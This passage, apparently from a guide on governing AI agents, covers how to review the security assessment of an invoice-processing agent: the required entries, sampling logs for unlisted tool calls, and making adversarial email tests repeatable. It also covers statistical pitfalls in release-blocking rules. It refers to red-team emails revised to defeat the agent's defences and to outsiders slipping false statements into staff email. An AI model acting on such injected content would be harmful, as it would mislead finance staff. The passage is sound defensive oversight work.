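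A study of whether the scores predict incidents would be difficult. If 2% of agents had a known incident each year, researchers who followed 100 agents for a year would expect only two of them to have one. Companies may also miss incidents that look like authorized changes in the logs. And if companies fix the agents with the highest scores, those agents may later have fewer incidents, which would make a useful score look as if it didn't predict them.

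Until someone does such a study, a company can use these scores to decide which agents to examine first, but a score below some threshold is not enough to approve an agent.

### What a reviewer should require

The person who approves an assessment needs enough detail to disagree with it. For the invoice agent with all three changes, the main entries might look like this.

| Requirement | Entry for the invoice agent | Reason to send it back |
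|---|---|---|
| Complete sources and actions | Four sources with everyone who can write to them; two consequential actions | Logs contain a source or tool that is not listed |
| Named owners | One finance manager for the agent, and one person for each remaining path | Only a department is named |
| Test counts | 60 emails, five runs each, with successes per email | Only a percentage is given |
| Residual paths | Public mailbox to staff email, with the possible loss and the reason for keeping it | Only an overall rating such as "low risk" is given |
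| Expiry date | Three months after the tests | No date, or no consequence when it passes |

A reviewer can check the lists without repeating the whole assessment. One way is to draw 20 random tool calls from the logs of the mail server and the supplier database, and look for each one in the record. If the record doesn't account for 10% of the calls, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one unaccounted-for call.

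Test counts should come with the model version, the prompt, the list of tools and the limits on the attacker, so that another tester can repeat the work. The reviewer should also ask who wrote the attacks, because sixty emails from an old public list are much weaker evidence than sixty from someone who knew the agent's defences and revised each email after it failed.

For each residual path, the owner should state what could go wrong and why the company accepts that risk. For example, the finance manager might accept that an outsider can occasionally get a false statement into an email to a clerk, because clerks phone the supplier before they approve a new account. That reason holds only as long as the clerks make the calls, so the reviewer should ask for records of them.

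The assessment should expire early if the model, the prompt or a tool changes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest repeating the tests automatically and blocking a new version if its Unsafe Action Rate rises by more than two percentage points for any type of attack. Their example uses 100 trials per type, which is too few for that rule. If the true rate is 5% before and after a change, chance alone will produce a rise of more than two points about one time in five. The company should run more trials per type, or repeat a failed test before it blocks the release.

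If the expiry date passes without a new assessment, the company should suspend the agent's right to propose bank changes. Clerks can handle three a week by hand until someone repeats the tests.
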